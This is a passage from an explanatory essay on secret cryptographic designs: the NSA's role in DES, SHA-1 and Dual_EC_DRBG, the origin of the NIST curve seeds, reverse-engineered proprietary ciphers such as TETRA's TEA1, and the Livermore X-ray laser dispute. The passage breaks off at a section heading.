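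Coppersmith was defending his own work and said he had strong opinions about it, but other evidence supports his account. The S-boxes have been public since the 1970s, so anyone can check them against his rules, and Hellman's group at Stanford had already worked out several of the rules from the tables in 1976. Tables chosen without knowledge of the attack would be unlikely to resist it this well.

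The request for secrecy seems to have come from the NSA. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) records IBM's explanation that the NSA's tests of the cipher had uncovered sensitive information and that the agency had asked the company not to discuss it. Coppersmith added that the design rules were kept secret because the attack worked against many ciphers and publication would have revealed it to other countries. The NSA must therefore have understood the technique by the mid-1970s, but it is less clear whether it found the attack before IBM did. The committee found that the agency had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, which could be true in either case.

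Because this knowledge was secret, some people designed ciphers without it, and their ciphers were vulnerable. In the 1980s the Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL. Bert den Boer attacked a four-round version in 1988 using some of the same ideas, and by 1990 Sean Murphy could break it with only 20 chosen messages.

### What the secret knowledge left out

IBM's designers had not anticipated *linear cryptanalysis*, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s. It exploits places where an S-box behaves almost like a plain XOR of its inputs. Against DES it needs about 10¹⁴ bytes of data, a tenth as much as the differential attack, and the attacker can use whatever messages the victim sends. IBM had a rule that no single output bit should be close to an XOR of input bits, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, it had no such rule for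 combinations of output bits. He thought one would have made DES stronger, though he still considered the new attack harder to carry out than trying every key.

The real danger to DES was that an attacker could try every key. The keys have 56 bits, which critics had said from the start was too short. In a 1979 speech, Inman, the NSA director, called the charge that his agency had tampered with DES to weaken it "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), writing in Stanford's magazine, compared this denial with an internal NSA history that the agency declassified in 2009. According to the history, the NSA had tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys, so the compromise reduced the work of trying them all by a factor of 256. A 48-bit key would have reduced it by a factor of 65,536.

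Part of this had been public since 1978, when the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". In the same paragraph, the committee concluded that the agency had not tampered with the design in any way. Perhaps its staff thought that persuasion wasn't tampering, or that the key's length wasn't part of the design. The committee's conclusion would have badly misled a customer who wanted to know whether the NSA had made DES easier to break.

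Outsiders' forecasts of how hard a 56-bit DES key would be to find were fairly good. At a government workshop in 1976, officials said a search for the key would take 17,000 years on their existing machines. Most participants thought a special-purpose machine costing $10 million to $12 million could do it in between six months and ten years. One scientist argued that a $72 million machine could do it in a day by 1990. In the mid-1990s, a group of cryptographers called 56-bit keys "increasingly inadequate" in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* and recommended at least 75 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

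Inman has since told Corrigan-Gibbs that the agency wanted to protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from "a country with a dedicated effort and capability to break the codes". By his account, the two secret interventions served the same aim. Strong S-boxes blocked shortcuts, so an attacker had to use brute force, and the short key kept brute force feasible for whoever had the most computing power.

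The implied assurance about the S-boxes proved correct, but the denial that the NSA had weakened DES did not, because the agency had pressed for a shorter key.

### The one-bit change from SHA-0 to SHA-1

A *hash function* reduces a file of any size to a short string, called its fingerprint. People usually sign the fingerprint instead of the file. Someone who can make two files with the same fingerprint, called a *collision*, can therefore get a signature on a harmless contract and attach it to a different one. In 1993 NIST published the Secure Hash Algorithm, which the NSA had designed. Its fingerprints have 160 bits, and finding a collision by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

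Two years later NIST replaced the algorithm with a revised version, SHA-1, and the original became known as SHA-0. The NSA had found a flaw but would not say what it was. The only change was an added instruction to rotate some strings of bits by one place.

SHA-0 and SHA-1 both treat a block of the file as 16 rows of 32 bits, then extend it to 80 rows by making each new row the XOR of four earlier ones. In SHA-0, each bit in a new row depends only on earlier bits in the same column. An attacker can therefore plan changes to a single column and search all 2¹⁶, or 65,536, of its possible starting patterns. SHA-1 also shifts each new row sideways by one place, so a change in one column soon spreads to its neighbours.

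In 1998 the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published *Differential Collisions in SHA-0*. Their method changes one bit of a column, then makes more changes over the next five steps to cancel the effect. Because the columns don't mix, they could search for the pattern of changes most likely to cancel completely. They estimated that finding a collision would take about 2⁶¹ attempts, roughly half a million times fewer than brute force. They found that the method was no faster than brute force against SHA-1.

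Within three years, then, outside research had confirmed the NSA's claim that it was fixing a real flaw. Chabaud and Joux's result doesn't prove that the agency had found the same attack, but its change is just what is needed to stop it. In this case, the unexplained choice plainly helped everyone who used the standard.

The SHA-1 episode says less for the NSA's foresight, because the agency had designed the faulty version itself and presumably didn't see the flaw until after publication. The repaired version, SHA-1, didn't last especially long either. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues found a way to produce SHA-1 collisions faster than brute force, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced one. Secret knowledge had been some fifteen years ahead of open research with DES, but by the 1990s, at least in this area of cryptography, the lead was down to about three.

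### The Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor

Most encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers a computer uses to make its keys can make the same keys. In 2006 NIST standardised several random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had developed (Mui, Tang and Walsh, 2025, *The Twisted Dual Elliptic Curve Deterministic Random Bit Generator*).

The generator's backdoor is easiest to see with the remainders from the key exchange that Williamson, Diffie and Hellman discovered. Suppose the standard publishes the numbers 3 and 11 and the divisor 17. The generator holds a secret internal number, say 6. It outputs the remainder when 3⁶ is divided by 17, which is 15, and replaces its internal number with the remainder of 11⁶, which is 8. Its next output will be the remainder of 3⁸, which is 16. When the numbers are large, an outsider who sees an output can't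 easily work back to the internal number, so the outputs look unpredictable.

But the person who wrote the standard may have picked a private number, 7, and published the remainder when 3⁷ is divided by 17, which is 11, rather than picking 11 at random. They could then raise the output, 15, to the 7th power and divide by 17, which leaves a remainder of 8. This is the generator's new internal number, and from it they could calculate every later output.

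The real generator uses points on an *elliptic curve*, the set of solutions to a certain kind of equation, instead of ordinary numbers. Points can be added, so a point can also be multiplied by a whole number. Multiplying is quick, but no published method makes it practical to reverse. The standard names two points, P and Q, and the backdoor is a number d such that P = dQ. Each output omits 2 of the 32 bytes an attacker needs. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) explains that this gives little protection, because the attacker can try all 65,536 values for the missing bytes, discard the half that don't correspond to any point on the curve, and use the next output to find the right one.

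Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed all this out in 2007. They said they weren't accusing NIST of deliberately inserting a backdoor, and nobody could have proved it from the standard, because P and Q look the same whether or not someone knows d. Brown and Vanstone had already described the same attack in a patent application. Shumow and Ferguson suggested letting users pick their own points, but the standard required products seeking government certification to use the official ones.

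The generator was also suspicious because it was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives in the same standard and its output was slightly biased. It is hard to see why anyone would choose it on its merits, yet the security company RSA made it the default in its software. After news that the NSA had paid RSA to use it, the company's chairman said that this choice had allowed its products to meet government certification requirements.

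In September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and *ProPublica* reported on secret NSA documents, leaked by Edward Snowden, that described a $250-million-a-year programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence its standards. The documents referred specifically to the generators that NIST had adopted in 2006. NIST reopened the standard for comment, advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, and removed it from the draft of the next version in 2014.

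Checkoway and colleagues then measured how useful the backdoor would be against TLS, the encryption that protects most websites. They couldn't use the NSA's d, if it has one, so they put their own points into real software and attacked that. With one RSA library, recovering the generator's state took about two and a half seconds on a small cluster of computers. With another RSA library and one configuration of Microsoft's software, it took about an hour. In OpenSSL, a widely used free library, they found a bug that stopped the generator from running at all. Nobody seems to have noticed the bug, which suggests that few people chose to use the generator in OpenSSL.

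Nobody outside the NSA has produced the secret number d, so a deliberate backdoor has not been strictly proven. Checkoway and colleagues wrote only that the agency "may have" engineered one. But an innocent explanation has to account for the unexplained points, the poor performance, the payment and the leaked documents together. Either way, the implied assurance failed, because other people cannot rely on a generator that is safe only if its designer never kept d.

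### The seeds of the NIST curves

The leak made people look again at an older standard. In 2000 NIST had published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and these became some of the most widely used in the world. Each has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, calculated using remainders after division by a large prime. Nearly every value of b should be safe, but someone could in principle pick one that made the encryption weak, as *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) explains.

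To guard against this, NIST published a *seed* for each curve, a string of 160 bits, and derived b from it using SHA-1. Nobody knows how to choose a seed that produces a particular b, so the designer couldn't start from a weak curve and work backwards. But the designer could have tried a huge number of seeds and kept one that gave a weak curve. In September 2013, Nemo, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list, pointed out in *Seed values for NIST curves* that designers usually avoid this suspicion by using numbers with an obvious origin, such as the square roots of 2 and 3 in SHA-1. The NSA had supplied random-looking seeds without explanation.

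*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) worked out what such a deception would require, treating seeds as one way a standards body can make a curve look trustworthy to the public. It did not try to establish which existing standards, if any, had been sabotaged. The security engineer Steve Weis filed a freedom-of-information request asking where the seeds had come from, and NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents (Weis, in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*).

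The best lead came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had generated the seeds. In 2014 he told the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein that he had hashed a humorous English sentence but couldn't remember which one. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), one recollection was that the sentence was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched. He died in early 2023. That October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 to anyone who could find the original sentences (Valsorda, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

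In October 2026 a team at Anthropic that included Weis announced that its Claude model had found the source of the seeds, which was a simple random number generator rather than sentences. Owen (2026) summarises the method in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Some of the team had already tried joke phrases without success. Claude instead tested whether the seeds looked like the output of the random number generators that came with 1990s computers. These multiply a number by a constant, add another constant and keep the remainder, which leaves patterns in the output. Some seeds for a related set of curves had a 0 at the start of every 32-bit stretch, a known quirk of one such generator that would appear by chance only once in 5,810 times. Generators of this type also run backwards as easily as forwards, so Claude could trace the seeds to their starting values, which were clock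 readings.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. For the P-256 curve, it starts the generator with the time 01:52:34 Universal Time on 16 August 1997 and tries successive 20-byte outputs as seeds. The 1,842nd output is the seed NIST published. Anyone can repeat the calculation to check this without trusting Anthropic or the NSA.

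A dishonest designer could still have searched for a convenient clock reading, but would have had few to choose from. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. Choosing among the first sixteen usable seeds after each reading raises the number of options to only about 2³⁰. The method that Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange described in 2017 for planting a weak curve needed 2⁷⁰ options, about a trillion times as many. Valsorda concludes that the finding completely rules out their method. The clock readings are also consistent with a person sitting down to run a program. The six behind the main curves and their close relatives all fall between about eight in the morning and ten at night in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, though six readings are thin evidence.

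Nobody has explained why about half the usable seeds never appeared in any standard. For P-256, the program should have stopped at the 876th output, which also gives a valid curve by every known rule. Valsorda suspects a bug that rejected good seeds about half the time, though he found no explanation that fits well. Owen adds that nobody has traced one of the seeds in the related set, or most of the *base points*, the fixed points from which users calculate their public keys. The skipped seeds gave the designer very little extra freedom, for example a choice between two seeds in the P-256 run.

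The implied assurance that nobody had rigged the curves held up as well as such a claim can. Solinas seems to have told his story in good faith, but it was wrong, and it sent people looking for the wrong thing for years. Mistaken memories like his are common, which is a reason for caution about Frazer's recollection, three decades after the event, that public-key cryptography began with an order about nuclear weapons.

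### Competence and motive

These standards give a fairly good picture of the NSA's technical ability. The agency knew important things before open researchers did, and its fixes for DES and SHA-0 worked. But it had published SHA-0 with the flaw, and the replacement lasted about ten years. Outsiders described the backdoor it put forward the year after NIST published the standard containing it. Valsorda wrote in his bounty announcement that the agency seemed "kinda bad at backdoors, not magical". A reader in 1977 or 1995 would therefore have been right to take seriously a hint that the NSA knew something, without assuming that it knew everything.

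The NSA's competence told outsiders very little about its motives. In its work on DES, it supported stronger S-boxes but also pressed for a shorter key. Judging the agency by the S-boxes would have led to too much trust in 2006. Many people instead judged it by Dual_EC_DRBG and suspected the curves for no good reason. Cook thinks this suspicion, which the NSA could have prevented in 1997 by writing down the time, held back adoption of the curves.

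Outsiders could have judged these choices better by asking who could exploit each one if it were a trick. The P and Q points allowed for a secret number that only their author would know, so the NSA could have used the backdoor while leaving American users protected from everyone else. A weak curve would offer no such protection. As Valsorda argued before anyone had found the clock readings, a rigged seed relies on a mathematical weakness that any foreign agency might also discover, and the US government's own systems use the standard. The short DES key fell in between, since it favoured whichever country could afford the biggest computers, which in 1977 was the United States.

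## Secret ciphers after they were reverse-engineered

The NSA published the ciphers in most of its standards and withheld only its reasons for the designs. Phone companies, lock makers and car-parts suppliers have often kept the cipher itself secret, contrary to *Kerckhoffs's principle* that a cipher should be safe even if only the key is secret. A secret cipher can still be sound, but anyone who sells one is making an assurance claim, at least by implication.

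Claims about secret ciphers are unusually easy to count because makers shipped the ciphers inside millions of cards, phones and car keys, and researchers later extracted many of them. *The (in)security of proprietary cryptography* (Verdult, 2015) surveys 19 of the most prominent cases, then describes five more systems that Verdult and his colleagues attacked themselves.

### How the designs came out

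Some secret ciphers leaked. In 1994 someone anonymously posted source code for RC4, a cipher sold under nondisclosure agreements, to a mailing list. Researchers worked out others by experiment. One team sent chosen inputs to the Texas Instruments chip in many car keys and deduced the cipher from the chip's outputs. Another analyzed Legic Prime, an access card used in hospitals, airports and military installations, by removing the layers of the chip one at a time, photographing each and working out the circuit from the pictures.

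In *Fuming Acid and Cryptanalysis*, Strobel, Driessen and colleagues describe how they reverse-engineered an electronic door lock made by the German company SimonsVoss. They dissolved the casing of the lock's processor in nitric acid, covered its memory with electrical tape and left the chip under an ultraviolet lamp for about 20 minutes. The light erased the setting that stops outsiders from reading the program, while the tape protected the program itself. The lock used a slightly altered version of DES that seemed reasonably secure, but a flaw in how the lock and key exchanged messages let an attacker bypass DES completely.

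### Fourteen failures out of sixteen

Three of the 19 entries in Verdult's survey were never secret. The phone cipher KASUMI could be downloaded free from a standards body's website, the Bluetooth cipher E0 appeared in the Bluetooth specification, and WEP, which protected early Wi-Fi networks, was a public standard built around RC4. The table lists the other 16, plus MIFARE Classic, a contactless card and the best known of the five systems in Verdult's own research.

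| Cipher or system | Used in | In use from | Public by | Best attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5/1 | mobile phones | 1990s | 1994 | finds the key from intercepted traffic alone | failed |
| A5/2 | mobile phones (export version) | 1990s | 1999 | the same, with negligible computing | failed |
| COMP128 | SIM cards | 1990s | 1998 | hardware attack finds the key from 8 chosen inputs | failed |
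| ORYX | American mobile data | 1995 | 1999 | finds a 96-bit key in about 2¹⁶ steps | failed |
| DSAA | cordless phones (log-in) | 1990s | 2009 | attacker poses as the base station | failed |
| DSC | cordless phones (calls) | 1990s | 2010 | decrypts an intercepted call | failed |
| GMR-1 | satellite phones | 2000s | 2012 | decrypts from intercepted traffic alone | failed |
| GMR-2 | satellite phones | 2000s | 2012 | finds the key from 50 to 65 bytes of known text | failed |
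| DST | car keys | 1990s | 2005 | tries all 40-bit keys in under a day | failed |
| KeeLoq | car and garage remotes | 1990s | 2006 | hardware attack finds the master key | failed |
| Legic Prime | access cards | 1990s | 2012 | copies a card from a distance | failed |
| SimonsVoss G1 | door locks | 1997 | 2013 | extracts the master secret | failed |
| SimonsVoss G2 | door locks | 2007 | 2013 | finds a user's key in seconds by radio | failed |
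| CSS | DVDs | 1990s | 1999 | finds a 40-bit key in 2²⁵ steps | failed |
| RC4 | web and Wi-Fi traffic | 1987 | 1994 | many weaknesses, serious if used carelessly | held up in part |
| Skipjack | Clipper chip | 1993 | 1998 | reaches 31 of 32 rounds | held up |
| MIFARE Classic | contactless cards | 1990s | 2008 | finds all keys from the card in minutes | failed |

An assurance claim counts as failed here if researchers published a practical way to recover keys, copy a device or read messages. By that test, 14 of the 16 (88%) failed. Adding the five systems from Verdult's own research, which all failed, would make it 19 of 21. It seems fairer to exclude them, because he probably wouldn't have given a whole chapter to a system he couldn't break.

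RC4 was the hardest cipher to classify. Verdult judged in 2015 that it was not broken in practice when used correctly, but cryptographers had been finding weaknesses in it for twenty years, and the internet's main standards body banned it from web encryption that year.

The test applies to the whole product, so a few ciphers do badly on it because of flaws elsewhere in the system. The best purely mathematical attack on KeeLoq took about 2^44.5 trial encryptions, which is a lot of computation to open a garage door. The serious damage came when researchers extracted the manufacturer's master key from the hardware. Strobel and colleagues note that the researchers could then copy a remote control by listening to it from several hundred metres away.

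Many of the other failures were more basic. Legic Prime had no secret key, so it was secure only as long as nobody discovered the method. ORYX had a 96-bit key, but an attacker could recover it in pieces, in about 65,000 steps instead of 2⁹⁶. Verdult describes the flaws in the systems he attacked as "often plain design mistakes", and it is hard to believe they would have survived a month of outside review.

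Export rules kept the stronger A5/1 out of many countries, so phone networks there used A5/2. Incompetence doesn't account for A5/2's weakness, but nobody has officially explained why those countries had to have a weaker cipher.

### TEA1 and its missing 48 bits

The best-documented case of deliberate weakening came to light after Verdult's survey. It involves TETRA, a radio system that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised in 1995. Police forces in more than a hundred countries use it, as do operators of pipelines, railways and power grids. ETSI published most of the standard but kept the ciphers secret. TEA1 was for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. TEA4 was little used.

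Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, recovered the first three from a Motorola radio and software for it that they found online. The software contained the ciphers in encrypted form, and the radio decrypted them only inside a protected part of its processor. The decryption method, AES, looks up values in a table. The researchers could push part of this table out of the processor's fast memory, which made some lookups slightly slower. They worked out the AES key by timing the processor as it decrypted thousands of random inputs, then used the key to decrypt the ciphers.

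TEA1 takes an 80-bit key, but the cipher first compresses it into a 32-bit register and never uses the original key again. This is like a door lock with a four-digit code that secretly adds up the digits and checks only the final digit of the total. The owner thinks there are 10,000 codes, but a burglar needs at most ten tries, because a thousand codes produce each final digit.

TEA1 reduces the number of possible keys from 2⁸⁰ to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, which makes the search 2⁴⁸ (about 280 trillion) times shorter. Meijer and colleagues tried all 2³² keys in 52 seconds on one ordinary graphics card. At the same speed, trying 2⁸⁰ keys would take about 460 million years.

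An attacker also has to recognise the right key. This is possible because TETRA base stations send some control messages four times, scrambled differently each time, and only the right key turns all four into the same text. The key found this way works on only one radio channel, because each channel mixes some public information about the network into the key. Meijer and colleagues combined the results from three channels to recover the full 80-bit key, which works across the whole network, in another seven minutes.

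ETSI did not dispute any of this. Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired its TETRA committee, told Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that "if it had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable". He said that the designers were a separate group of experts, some of whom worked for governments, and that his committee's predecessors hadn't known about the reduction until they received the finished cipher. Equipment makers knew about the reduction, but the secrecy agreements made it difficult for their customers to find out, and most didn't know.

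An ETSI spokeswoman denied that there was any backdoor and said that export rules determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that this was the definition of a backdoor. Alich, Askeland and colleagues make a more important point in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*, which is that ETSI could have specified a 32-bit key if the rules required one. Export control explains why TEA1 was weak, but not why ETSI described the key as 80 bits long.

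Murgatroyd also thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, which is very hard to accept. A 32-bit key has about 17 million times fewer possible values than the 56-bit DES key, which critics had called too short since the 1970s. A machine as fast as the one that cracked DES in 1998 would have tried every 32-bit TEA1 key in a fraction of a second. Crypto Museum has a video of TEA1 being broken on a laptop from 1998.

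Anyone who learned TEA1's design could exploit its weakness, whereas only the holder of a secret number could use the Dual_EC_DRBG backdoor. Foreign intelligence services could presumably have bought, stolen or extracted the design at any time in those 25 years, while the pipeline operators were the people least likely to know about the weakness.

### The second layer

Murgatroyd advised users who needed high security to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that scrambles a message all the way from one radio to the other. In 2025 the same three researchers reported on a version of this layer that they had extracted from a Sepura radio. It used AES, a well-tested public design, with a 128-bit key, but one variant cut the key to 56 bits before using it. That makes a search through every possible key 2⁷² (about 5 × 10²¹) times shorter and leaves a key as short as the one in DES.

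The makers' defence again rested on export rules. According to heise online's *Digital public authority radio*, Murgatroyd, who had left the chair by then, said that suppliers and customers choose the algorithm and key between themselves and "must always comply with export control regulations". The Hacker News reported ETSI's reply that the layer was not part of its standard and that an industry association had produced it. Both replies may be accurate, but they don't help a police force that thought it had bought 128-bit encryption. According to heise online, the makers had not been open with customers about the reduction. A full-strength variant also exists, and Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* (2025) notes that it isn't clear who has been using the weak one.

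### TEA2 and TEA3 fared better

Meijer and colleagues found no serious weakness in the part of TEA2 or TEA3 that does the scrambling, but TEA3 had a peculiar look-up table. Such tables normally give a different output for every input, whereas in this one two inputs give the same output and one possible output never appears. A cryptographer Zetter consulted said that the table "absolutely reeks of a deliberate backdoor" and predicted a published attack within six months or a year. Murgatroyd had asked British government cryptographers, who told him the table did not weaken the cipher. Zetter reasonably replied that they would say so whether or not it was true.

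Alich and colleagues then examined TEA3 in depth and found that the register holding the key splits into two 40-bit halves and repeats after about 2⁴⁰ states. It should run through as many as 2⁸⁰. This flaw would give an attacker a shortcut against roughly three-quarters of all keys if the frame number, which the cipher mixes in so that each message is scrambled differently, were at least 32 bits long, but it is only 29. Another attack would need 2⁶⁷ bytes of the cipher's output, or about 150 billion gigabytes, and would hardly be faster than trying every key.

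TEA3 has held up so far, though its three-bit margin is uncomfortably small and the designers have not explained their choices. The British cryptographers seem to have been right. The independent expert who suspected a deliberate weakness was wrong, at least about how soon somebody would exploit it. An odd-looking secret design is worth investigating, but the oddity alone didn't show that TEA3 was weak.

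TETRA radios were vulnerable even when their cipher was sound. They set their clocks from broadcasts that anyone can forge, and the time determines how the cipher scrambles a message. With a fake base station, an attacker can turn a radio's clock back so that it scrambles a new message in the same way as an old one. An attacker who can guess what the new message says can then read the old one. This attack works with every TETRA cipher. Meijer and colleagues point out that anyone could have found it in the public part of the standard, and they suspect that the secrecy around the ciphers discouraged researchers from looking. In 2025 they added that networks running several ciphers use the same network key for all of them, so an attacker who recovers it through TEA1 can also read traffic protected by TEA2 or TEA3.

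### Skipjack

Skipjack is the main exception in the table. The NSA designed it for the Clipper chip, which the US government began promoting in 1993 as a way to encrypt phone calls. The government would hold a copy of every chip's key so police with legal authority could listen in. The cipher was classified, and critics said nobody could trust it.

The government responded by inviting five outside cryptographers to study the classified Skipjack design. They had only a few weeks and relied partly on the NSA's own tests. In July 1993 they published an interim report saying that they saw no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut for breaking it. They also said that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret, so by their account it satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle.

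The panel also forecast how long Skipjack would resist brute force. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than a DES key, so a search takes 2²⁴ times as much work. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years (24 × 1.5) for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.

The NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, which let outsiders check the panel's verdict. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds. They identified differences between messages that could never arise partway through the cipher, and ruled out every key that would have produced one. The attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not extend to the full 32 rounds. One later paper claimed an attack on the full cipher, but Verdult noticed that its author afterwards published a much weaker attack without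 mentioning the first. Verdult found no practical attack in the literature.

One round is a thin margin, and Skipjack's survival is less impressive than it might look, because the Clipper chip had failed commercially by about 1996 and many cryptographers soon lost interest in the cipher. Still, some of the best cryptographers attacked it and did not break it, as the panel had predicted. The panel had seen the whole design, and its members signed a public report that could have embarrassed them later, whereas TETRA's users had no comparable assurance.

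The panel's interim report covered only the cipher. In 1994 Matt Blaze showed that users could forge the data meant to give police access to a chip's key, because only a 16-bit checksum protected that data. The chip was therefore more reliable at keeping calls secret than at giving the government access to them.

### Did researchers pick weak targets?

The published cases must overstate how often secret ciphers fail, at least to some extent. Someone who spends a year extracting a cipher and finds nothing wrong with it has little to publish, and people who compile lists of secret ciphers tend to remember the disasters. *All Cops Are Broadcasting* (Meijer, 2023), a set of slides for a talk on TETRA, lists 16 secret ciphers and cipher makers under the heading "Violators don't fare well" but omits Skipjack and RC4. Verdult's survey is a better sample because it includes both, but he chose prominent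 cases, and a cipher usually becomes prominent when someone breaks it.

Three entries in Verdult's survey were never secret. KASUMI has held up in the way phone networks use it, but researchers found a practical attack on E0 and can recover a WEP key in five seconds on an ordinary computer. Three cases prove very little, but two failures among three public designs suggest that a good part of the 88% comes from how ciphers get into surveys like this one and would remain without any secrecy.

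The TETRA ciphers are a sample with less of this bias. Meijer and colleagues chose their radio because its ciphers were in software, which is easier to extract than a circuit, and they took whatever ciphers they found. Of the three traffic ciphers they recovered, one failed and two have held up. Adding these three to the 16 lowers the failure rate to 15 out of 19, or 79%.

Cipher failures also stay hidden for other reasons. Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum had obtained TEA1 from an anonymous source and spotted its flaw, but did not intend to publish. Verdult describes legal pressure not to publish some of his group's results. An intelligence agency that breaks a cipher normally keeps this secret and continues listening.

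The true failure rate among recovered ciphers could be as low as half only if somebody had extracted and studied 11 more sound ones without writing about them, and no failures had gone unreported. That is possible but seems unlikely. It is much less clear how far the rate applies to ciphers that nobody has recovered. Most of the ciphers in the table date from the 1990s, when export rules favoured short keys, and many had to run on very cheap chips. Researchers could also buy the products that used them, which they can't do with the guarded equipment that holds military ciphers. Skipjack, the only cipher in the table that the NSA designed, also withstood analysis best.

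## Classified weapons and intelligence projects reviewed by auditors and panels

Outsiders can't buy a secret weapon and take it apart, so they mostly learn whether it works from auditors or experts to whom a government has given access. These reviewers usually have to judge performance claims. They see far more than the public does, but they answer only their clients' questions, and their published reports omit much of what they see.

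The best-documented case is the X-ray laser weapon that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California tried to develop in the 1980s. Two of the laboratory's physicists told senior officials that it could transform missile defence. The manager in charge of the work thought they were exaggerating, and Congress's auditors later reviewed the dispute.

### A laser powered by a nuclear bomb

An atom that has absorbed energy normally releases it as a photon, a particle of light. If a photon of the same energy passes by first, it makes the atom release its own photon early and in the same direction. These two photons can trigger two more atoms, and so on. Unexcited atoms absorb photons instead, so the light grows into a laser beam only while excited atoms outnumber unexcited ones.

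With X-rays this is very hard to arrange, because the excited atoms lose their energy almost immediately. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* recounts that in 1975 two Livermore physicists, George Chapline and Lowell Wood, estimated how long the atoms keep it as 10⁻¹⁵ seconds multiplied by the square of the wavelength in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). For a wavelength of 14 ångströms, that is about a fifth of a trillionth of a second. Ordinary mirrors don't reflect X-rays, so the photons can't bounce through the material repeatedly as they do in most lasers. Because they get only one pass, designers use a long, thin rod. Photons travelling along the rod trigger many atoms, and the other photons escape through the sides.

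A nuclear bomb gives off an X-ray flash intense enough to excite such a rod. In 1981, a leaked account in *Aviation Week* described a weapon in which a single bomb in space would power about 50 rods, each 1 to 2.5 metres long and aimed at a different missile. The rods would emit their beams for a few billionths of a second before the explosion destroyed them. Critics asked how anyone could point 50 thin rods at 50 moving targets without making the rods vibrate.

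The beam also had to be narrow. If it spread by one part in 10,000, it would be 100 metres wide after 1,000 kilometres, and each square metre of the target would receive less than a seven-thousandth of the energy. Livermore therefore set its goals in terms of *brightness*, the power per unit of solid angle, so a beam that spreads a tenth as much is a hundred times as bright.

The laboratory tested the idea underground in Nevada. Equipment failed in the first test, in 1978. In November 1980, two different designs both appeared to work. The sensors failed again in March 1983, three days after President Reagan announced the research effort that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". A test on 16 December 1983 succeeded.

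### What Teller wrote and Woodruff didn't send

Six days after that test, Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the development of the hydrogen bomb, wrote to Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth. He said that three quantities measured in the test were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, includes excerpts from this letter and later ones.

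Roy Woodruff, the associate director responsible for the programme, drafted a correction. He wanted to replace "essentially quantitative" with "solid qualitative", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely. He also wanted to tell Keyworth that the laser was not ready for engineering and that many physics questions remained open. Livermore's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send the letter. Batzel later explained that Keyworth was a physicist and knew that Teller was a "technical optimist".

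A year later, on 28 December 1984, Teller wrote to the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the national security adviser Robert McFarlane about Super-Excalibur, a proposed X-ray laser that would be far brighter than the original design, Excalibur. He told Nitze that "a single X-ray laser module the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles flew into its field of view. At that point Super-Excalibur was mainly a theory. The laboratory had begun experiments on possible components but had not tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

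In another draft letter, Woodruff wrote that even Excalibur's brightness was out of reach that century at current funding, though about $150 million a year might bring it closer. A full weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He considered a device like the one Teller had described "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send the letter, this time mainly because it asked Nitze for money outside the normal budget process.

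Woodruff was only partly silenced. He met Keyworth briefly and talked with Nitze for about two hours, going through Teller's letter in detail. But he left nothing in writing with Nitze and didn't get to put his case to McFarlane. An Energy Department reviewer later conceded that the record would have been more complete if Woodruff's views had been better documented.

Woodruff resigned as associate director in October 1985 and filed a grievance in April 1987. The *Los Angeles Times* made it public that October in "Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says". Woodruff accused Teller and Wood of giving policy makers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" statements, but said the public would never learn which statements these were because the information was "legitimately classified". The University of California, which ran the laboratory, called the dispute a valid difference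 of opinion.

### What the auditors did and didn't judge

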